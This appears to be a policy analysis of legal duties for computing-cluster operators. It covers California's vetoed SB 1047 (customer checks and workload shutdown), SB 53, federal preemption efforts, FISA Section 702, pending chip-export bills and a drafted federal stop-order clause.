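States have a general power to legislate for public safety, within the limits of the Constitution and federal law, so a state could require a cut-off switch without relying on an old federal statute, declaring an emergency or showing a foreign interest. California's legislature tried this in August 2024 when it passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Most of the bill concerned developers of very large AI models, but one section would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify their customers and be able to shut down those customers' work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so the duties never took effect.

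### Which clusters and which customers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a computing cluster almost as President Biden's executive order did, with the same thresholds of 100 gigabits per second for networking and 10^20 operations per second for computing. The bill omitted the order's condition that the machines be in a single data center, so an operator probably could not have avoided it by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings. The bill also did not require the cluster, the operator or the customer to be in California.

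An operator's duties would have begun when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model". Until 2027, that meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, based on average cloud prices when training started. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model, or training it further on additional data, would also have counted if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have set both operation thresholds.

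Because of the cost condition, the duties depended partly on the price of renting chips. In 90 days, 20,000 H100s can complete about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic. Renting them for that long costs $86.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, which is too little for a covered model, but $108 million at $2.50, which is enough. A customer who already had a covered model could complete a large enough fine-tuning job on the same chips in about 22 days, so the operator would also have needed to know whether the customer was starting from one.

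### What operators had to do

The bill required each operator to have written policies and procedures to:

- obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, means and source of payment, e-mail address and telephone number;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- validate the information and repeat the assessment before each further use, if the customer repeatedly used that much computing;
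- record the IP addresses from which the customer used or administered the cluster, with dates and times;
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request;
- be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources the customer was using to train or operate models.

The bill would have satisfied the first test duty, customer identification, for both foreign and American customers, which IEEPA cannot do. But its checks were looser than those Commerce proposed in 2024, which would have required providers to verify a foreign customer's identity before opening an account. SB 1047 expressly required validation only for repeat customers, so a customer using a false name might have finished a training run before the operator had to check the name.

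SB 1047 did not contain the second test duty, because it required operators to record their assessments but not to report them. Developers had to send the Attorney General a compliance statement, but the deadline was 30 days after they first used or released a model for purposes beyond training and evaluation. The state might therefore not have learned of a training run until months after it ended, unless the Attorney General regularly asked the large operators for their records. Those requests would probably have needed subpoenas, because the federal Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that sell computer processing to the public from giving customer records to a government without legal process.

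The bill covered the technical part of the third test duty, the ability to stop a workload on a lawful order. It was less clear about who could give the order. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction against a violation, so a judge could probably have ordered a developer that broke the law to stop training. The bill did not specify when an operator had to shut down a workload, or whether a judge could order an operator to do so if the operator had broken no rule itself.

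The bill treated a company that trained models in its own data center as a developer, and it required developers to have the ability to shut down their training and models before they started training. It thus covered in-house training, which Commerce's IEEPA proposal would not have covered.

### The shutdown clause compared with CALEA

Like CALEA, the shutdown clause required a result and let the company choose how to achieve it. An operator could have complied by closing the customer's account or cutting power to the machines. It would not have needed to separate one dangerous model from the customer's other work, a much harder task.

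CALEA surrounded its requirements with procedures and concessions that SB 1047 lacked.

| | CALEA | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Who settles what compliance requires | Industry bodies, the FCC on petition, and courts | Courts, in suits by the Attorney General |
| Effect of following an industry standard | The carrier complies | None stated; operators had to "consider" best practices and federal guidance |
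| Relief from excessive cost | The FCC can find compliance not reasonably achievable | None |
| Cost of changing old equipment | The government pays, or the carrier can generally wait until it upgrades | The operator pays |
| Time to comply | Four years | Until January 1, 2025, about three months after the governor's decision |
| Who may use the capability | The carrier's own employee, with lawful authorization | No rule |

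Without a specialist regulator, operators would have had no official answer on what "promptly" meant. A day's delay matters little for a three-month training run, but it could matter a lot if a finished model is attacking a power grid. The bill would have let a state agency make rules on the size thresholds and on audits of developers, but not on the cluster duties. This gap was probably tolerable because a shutdown is simpler than an interception. The FCC had to settle technical details partly because carriers deliver intercepted calls to the government in a usable format, whereas an operator that stops a customer's machines has nothing to deliver.

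The lack of rules about using the shutdown switch was a more serious defect. A hacker or a careless employee with access to the switch could halt a customer's legitimate work. The bill required developers to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when they shut down a model, but did not require the same of operators.

The Attorney General could have sued an operator for up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. A $50,000 penalty would have been less than 0.1 percent of the $86.4 million rental described above. A court could also have ordered compliance and awarded damages. For violations from 2026 onward that caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty would have risen to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and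 30 percent for a repeat violation. The bill did not limit this heavier penalty to developers, so the state might have sought it from an operator.

### Supporters, opponents and the veto

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that June, described the cluster section as "know your customer" requirements and called the bill's demands "not onerous".

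The committee gave three reasons for that view. The bill affected only models trained with over $100 million of computing power, its risk assessments resembled what developers already claimed to do, and developers had to be able to shut down only models they controlled. The last two reasons do not apply to cloud operators, which would have had to be able to shut down other companies' models. But operators already routinely close customers' accounts, so the committee's conclusion was probably right for them too.

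The June version would have imposed more duties on cloud companies. Operators would have had to give their records on request to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, as well as to the Attorney General. They would also have had to publish a uniform price schedule and avoid unlawful discrimination in price or access. The legislature removed both requirements before it passed the bill.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He mentioned companies that supply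 computing power just once, when describing whom the bill covered, and did not criticize their duties.

His argument about size is weaker against the cluster duties than against the rest of the bill. A developer can test what its model does, so the state could base the developer's duties on the test results. But a cluster operator usually sees only how much computing a customer uses, so any rule requiring it to watch for danger has to start from usage.

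Newsom wrote that a California-only approach to regulation "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, provided it was based on evidence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he also announced that day that his administration had enlisted leading figures in the field to help the state.

Exactly a year later he signed another bill by Wiener, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations must report serious safety incidents and may not retaliate against safety staff who disclose dangers. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

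SB 53 contains no duties for cluster operators, so a cloud company has duties under it only if it also develops frontier models. The bill also dropped SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their own models. It kept only one part of SB 1047's plans for computing clusters, a proposed public research cluster called CalCompute, and even the planning for it depends on the legislature providing money.

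### How far one state's law can reach

SB 1047's cluster section contained no territorial limit, so on its face it covered a rental even if the cloud provider had its headquarters in Washington State, its chips in Iowa and its customer in Texas. A provider with sites in several states would probably have applied California's checks at all of them, because customers can move work between sites and one set of procedures is cheaper to run than several.

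Challengers could have attacked this reach under the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts read Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce as also limiting state laws that affect it. A state generally may not favor its own businesses over those of other states, and a court can strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs bred in tight confinement, although nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. The Court refused to hold a state law invalid merely because it changes how companies operate elsewhere. That ruling would have helped California defend SB 1047, which did not favor Californian operators. But the pork law applied to sales in California, and renting chips in Iowa to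 a customer in Texas involves no sale in California. California could have answered that a model trained in Iowa can harm people in Los Angeles, but a court might still have held that the state could not regulate a transaction with no other connection to California.

The legislature could have made the law more likely to survive in court by covering only clusters or customers in California, but customers could then have avoided it by renting clusters elsewhere through an office in another state.

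Challenges of this kind remain a threat to state laws after *Ross*. In February 2026 a federal court in Oregon blocked enforcement of a state packaging law against members of NAW, a wholesalers' association, finding serious questions under the Commerce Clause and the Due Process Clause. The association then joined 17 states in suing over a similar California law (NAW, 2026). The Oregon order is weak evidence of how courts would treat a cluster law, because it came before a full trial and packaging fees differ greatly from customer checks.

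State disclosure laws also face a First Amendment challenge. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is contesting a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. A trial judge refused to suspend the law, and the company appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear a broad ruling could also undermine SB 53. A broad enough ruling could even affect private records of customers' names and payments.

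### Federal efforts to displace state laws

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and SB 1047 did not apply where federal law preempted it. A president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, instead told agencies to use their existing powers. It directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. It also directed the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive practices displaces state law.

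Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress, but told them not to propose overriding lawful state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general permitting reforms. Read literally, this exception would protect a law like SB 1047's cluster section. But the reference to permitting suggests that the drafters had land, power and construction in mind, so the White House could argue that the exception doesn't cover customer checks. The exception limits only the proposed bill, so the task force could still sue over a cluster law.

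According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), none of these efforts had produced a preemption statute by late November 2026. The FTC had only sought comments on a proposed policy statement, and EPIC argued that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. The Justice Department and xAI had sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state replaced it with a weaker one in May before any court ruled.

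Federal pressure can help defeat a state AI bill without a court ruling. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from large AI developers. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

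The preemption clauses before Congress mostly concern developers. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas, and one of its authors is rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that an earlier House draft would have blocked state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. That wording might have covered a duty on computing clusters that applies only when a customer uses enough computing to train a large model.

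Not all state officials want states to regulate the risks that SB 1047's cluster duties addressed. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, defended state AI laws at a Washington panel on December 1. But *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

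## What Congress has enacted and proposed

In April 2024 Congress widened the class of companies that intelligence agencies can order to help them surveil foreigners, apparently to include data centers. The change was not made to oversee AI. Several newer bills deal with advanced chips and the companies that rent them out, and in December 2026 three of these bills were close to becoming law as part of the annual defense bill.

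### The 2024 surveillance amendment

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government monitor foreigners abroad without a warrant. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) explains that this surveillance relies on the compelled help of American companies classed as electronic communication service providers. A company that receives a written directive must supply the information, facilities or assistance officials need. The government pays for the help, and the company can challenge the directive in the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

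That court held that the definition did not cover one kind of company. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that opposed the 2024 change to the definition, The New York Times identified it as a data center for cloud computing. Before 2024, the definition's catch-all clause covered other communication service providers with access to communications. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act extended it to any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. Congress excluded some businesses, such as hotels and restaurants.

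The Senate Intelligence Committee called this a "technical modification" in the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement on the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024). The Brennan Center replied that the administration had chosen broad words so that nobody could infer which kind of company it had in mind. The digital rights group EFF warned that the wording could cover landlords and maintenance workers. Senator Mark Warner, then the committee's chairman, promised to narrow the definition, but the civil liberties group Restore the Fourth pointed out that the scope of his proposed fix was classified. The critics are right that the text covers many businesses that have little to do with data centers, in addition to data centers themselves.

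The amendment probably changed little for the largest cloud companies, because the definition already covered companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public. It matters more for a company that houses other companies' servers.

Section 702 does not require a data center to build anything in advance, and a company has no duties under it until it receives a directive. A directive concerns the communications of foreign targets, so it cannot make a provider verify its customers, report training runs or stop a workload. It could still require new engineering. A 2026 Senate bill would put demands for technical assistance under court supervision, repeal the wider definition of a provider and extend Section 702 for four years.

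The 2024 act renewed Section 702 for only two years, and Congress then extended it to April 30, 2026. Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* notes that the extension left Section 702's future uncertain. The government has previously renewed its directives shortly before a deadline, on the theory that they remain valid after the statute expires.

### Four bills on chips and remote access

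The *Remote Access Security Act*, H.R. 2683, would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control under ECRA. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee.

Under the bill, BIS would decide by rule which rentals need a license; the bill itself would require nothing of providers. It would remove most of the doubt about BIS's authority for its November 2026 rule on foreign data centers. BIS could probably also use the new power within the United States, because every item in the country is already subject to its regulations. If so, BIS could require a provider to get a license before renting 20,000 chips in Virginia to a Chinese company, and could make a working meter and cut-off a condition of that license. The bill concerns foreign access, so it would not give BIS authority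 over rentals to American customers.

The Chip Security Act would impose a capability duty on chip exporters rather than cloud providers. It would direct Commerce to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventory. The mechanism would have to be in place before any investigator asked where a chip was. It would not show who was renting the chip or what they were running on it.

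An industry group that includes Nvidia had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialize in AI chips) outside the United States to install software that can track the location of Nvidia's processors for government audits. The announcement undercuts the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it is weaker evidence that the software would catch an operator that wanted to hide its chips.

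The AI OVERWATCH Act mainly puts duties on the Commerce Department. According to a summary by FDD Action (2026), a national security advocacy group, the Senate version introduced in April would ban exports of the most capable chips to adversaries. It would also require Commerce to make certifications to Congress and give it 30 days' notice before licensing less capable chips for countries of concern. In the July version, Commerce would have to certify that the exports would not "facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties", according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Commerce could hardly certify that without asking exporters and data centers how they check their customers, so some of the burden would probably fall on them.

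Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act on June 26, 2026. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would loosen limits on disclosing customer records so that cloud companies could tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) says instead that the bill's text would require know-your-customer rules to show whether certain foreign entities were using American data centers to train AI models.

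The two sponsors also described the bill differently. Gottheimer said it gave companies the legal clarity to report bad actors, while Moolenaar said it would "require" them to verify their users' identity. Both accounts could be accurate if the bill makes the checks compulsory and the reports voluntary. If the bill covers only voluntary reporting, it creates no duty, and a provider could stay silent to keep a large customer.

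| Bill | What it would do | Who would have the duty | Agency and legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS require licenses for remote access | Nobody until BIS issued a rule | BIS, under an amended ECRA |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring | Exporters of advanced AI chips | Commerce, through export controls |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban some exports and require certifications for others | Chip exporters and Commerce itself | Commerce, through export licenses |
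| Cloud Security Act | Allow reports of suspected misuse, and perhaps require customer checks | Providers, if the checks are compulsory | Commerce, through a change to the law on disclosing customer records |

### What the final defense bill contains

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year, and members often attach other bills to it because a president is unlikely to veto it. The House passed its version for fiscal 2027 on July 22, 2026. The Senate did not take up its own version, because a vote to begin debate failed on July 14, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Leaders of the two chambers therefore had to negotiate the final text.

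Eastland reported on December 4 that the final package would include the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Her sources said Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval the negotiators needed. The negotiators had not yet released the text, and neither chamber had voted on the package.

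The OVERWATCH Act in that package also contains provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centers. If those provisions cover only overseas data centers, as Eastland's description suggests, a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a US data center. Only the separate Remote Access Security Act would clearly let BIS restrict those rentals, and Eastland does not list it in the package.

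Reports conflict on how long the OVERWATCH Act's ban on the best chips would last. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version that would permanently ban both sales to China and remote access. Eastland gives a minimum of 18 months. Her figure is probably more reliable because it is more recent and matches the July version. An 18-month ban that began in late December 2026 could expire in June 2028, while President Trump was still in office.

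The House version of the defense bill would also renew the Defense Production Act through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. The act currently expires on December 11, and providers can't count on the renewal until negotiators publish the final text.

The package could still change. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips, but negotiators dropped it from that year's defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. The politics have since shifted, partly because of allegations that one of Nvidia's large customers in Singapore helped supply restricted chips to China. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the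 chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing as high as 65 percent. He gave that estimate before Scott's approval became public, so the odds have probably improved.

### The FRONTIER Act and the gap at home

The most prominent House bill on AI safety is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Obernolte's office said in a statement that the bill's coverage depends on how much a developer spends on AI research. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, the bill would require model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits, and risk-management frameworks. The largest developers would also have to undergo independent evaluation and report serious safety incidents.

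As the sponsors describe it, the bill puts no duty on a company for renting out computing power, though Microsoft or Google could have duties as developers. Trahan's planned additions also concern developers. They would expand incident reporting and introduce audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

None of these bills would require providers in the United States to identify their American customers, report those customers' training runs or be able to stop their workloads. They also would not give any agency a role like the FCC's under CALEA. The bills on computing power concern China and other adversaries, and the bill on American AI companies concerns their models.

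### What a compute statute would need

CALEA could be short on one subject because other laws already told judges when to authorize a wiretap. No equivalent law tells a judge when to stop a training run. A compute statute would therefore have to create the power to order a stop as well as the duty to be able to carry one out. It would also need clauses to:

- define the clusters it covers by size, include those that a company uses for its own models, and let an agency adjust the threshold as chips improve;
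- name that agency and say that it "shall" make rules, as CALEA does;
- require providers to identify customers and report runs above the threshold, with an exception to the law that restricts disclosure of customers' records;
- let a provider contest a demand for records before it faces a penalty;
- divide the cost of changing existing data centers between providers and the government;
- set penalties that matter to a large provider, since CALEA's maximum of $10,000 a day is about 1 percent of the daily rent for 20,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour;
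- say which state laws it overrides;
- leave out an expiry date, and require the agency to report to Congress every few years on whether the duties still work.

A clause on stopping workloads could read as follows.

1. A company that operates a computing cluster in the United States above the size set by the Commerce Department must be able to stop all of one customer's work on that cluster within an hour of receiving a stop order, without stopping other customers' work. A company that uses its own cluster counts as a customer.
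2. The company may choose how to stop the work. The department may not require or forbid a particular design. A company that follows an industry standard accepted by the department complies with paragraph 1.
3. A federal judge may issue a stop order after finding strong evidence that the work is likely to cause mass casualties or severe damage to critical infrastructure, and that a narrower order would not prevent the harm.
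4. If the harm is likely to occur before a judge can rule, the Secretary of Commerce may issue the order. It ends after 48 hours unless a judge confirms it.
5. Only the company's own employees may operate the control, and only to carry out a stop order or to test it. They must preserve the customer's data and unfinished model unless the judge orders otherwise. The customer may ask for a hearing, which the judge must hold within five days.
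6. The company must test the control every year, protect it from intruders and tell the department about any unauthorized use.
7. The department may excuse a company for up to two years at a time if the company shows that it cannot reasonably comply.
8. A customer may not sue a company for obeying a stop order in good faith.

Paragraphs 2, 5 and 7 adapt CALEA's protections for carriers. The 48-hour limit resembles the one in the wiretap law's emergency procedure, which lets officials begin an interception if they apply for a judge's approval within 48 hours. Paragraph 1 applies to all of a customer's work because providers cannot yet single out one model from usage data alone.

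A complete stop could do serious harm if the customer were an AI company whose models hospitals were using. The judge would therefore have to consider a narrower order first, such as one that stopped training but left finished models running. The provider might not be able to carry out that order alone, so the judge would probably need to address the order to the customer as well.

Paragraph 3 would be the hardest to agree on. Evidence that an unfinished model is likely to cause mass casualties will usually be disputed, and a judge who demanded strong proof might never stop a run in time. A lower standard would stop more of the dangerous runs but also more harmless ones, and a developer can lose its lead over competitors if a run is delayed by a few weeks. Congress could instead pass a separate licensing or safety law and let a judge stop any run that violated it, since a violation would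 be easier to prove.

The clause would also work better for training than for finished models. A training run of this size needs a large cluster for weeks, so it has few places to move. A customer can copy a finished model to another provider in hours. The government would then need another order for that provider, or could do nothing if the provider was abroad.

### The case for acting without Congress

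A new statute might take years to pass and could then expire or become outdated. Congress often sets expiry dates, as it did for Section 702 and the DPA. CALEA has none, but its definitions date from 1994 and fit cloud computing poorly. A compute statute written around today's chips could become outdated too if developers found ways to train dangerous models with much less computing power.

The government could act sooner as a customer by refusing to buy cloud services from any company that lacked meters and cut-offs. Congress has already used procurement to shape AI policy. The fiscal 2026 defense act required the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses and guidelines for buying more, according to LawAI, the institute that published Bullock's memorandum.

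The president has less freedom than an ordinary customer to set contract terms. Several federal appeals courts refused to let President Biden enforce a COVID-19 vaccine requirement for federal contractors because they doubted that a law about economical and efficient purchasing allowed it. A requirement for meters and cut-offs on machines that do government work would be easier to defend, but it would not cover the commercial clusters where developers train their largest models. A company could refuse the terms and lose the business, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

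BIS can act quickly too, by adding conditions to export licenses, but these bind only companies that need a license. Voluntary commitments can also cover companies that don't. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. According to NDTV Profit, the six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest compute providers, did not sign.

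Nvidia's tracking software is a better example of what companies can do without a statute. Nvidia can impose it through its contracts with cloud companies, which need its chips, and it announced the requirement before Congress had passed the Chip Security Act. But it acted while Congress was threatening to legislate, and could drop the requirement once that pressure eased.

Supporters of legislation can answer that Congress chooses whether a statute expires and can limit how outdated its thresholds become by letting an agency update them. They can also point out that a president can readily loosen controls that depend on his discretion. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 11, 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, although none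 had shipped by then. The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that the pending bills would turn these controls into law that a future president could not trade away.

That argument is too strong for a ban that may last only 18 months, but it holds for a permanent duty. A procurement term or license condition can end with the next contract or rule, while repealing a statute takes an act of Congress. The faster measures are still worth having, because they would show what meters and cut-offs cost and could produce an industry standard that a later statute could adopt. But officials may come to treat them as a substitute for a statute. In November 2025, the FCC cited carriers' voluntary commitments when it withdrew its ruling on their security duties.

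### The next Congress

Bills that have not become law by January 3, 2027, will expire with the current Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Republican leaders therefore have a reason to settle the chip measures in the defense bill while they still run the negotiations.

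Democrats have promised investigations of AI companies and of the administration's chip exports, but they have not agreed on who will write AI legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because they want to keep their authority over the subject. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has proposed letting the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. This is close to a power to order a stop, but it applies to the release of a model rather than the computing power behind it.

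A compute statute would also need Republican support. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have. If President Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, overriding the veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.
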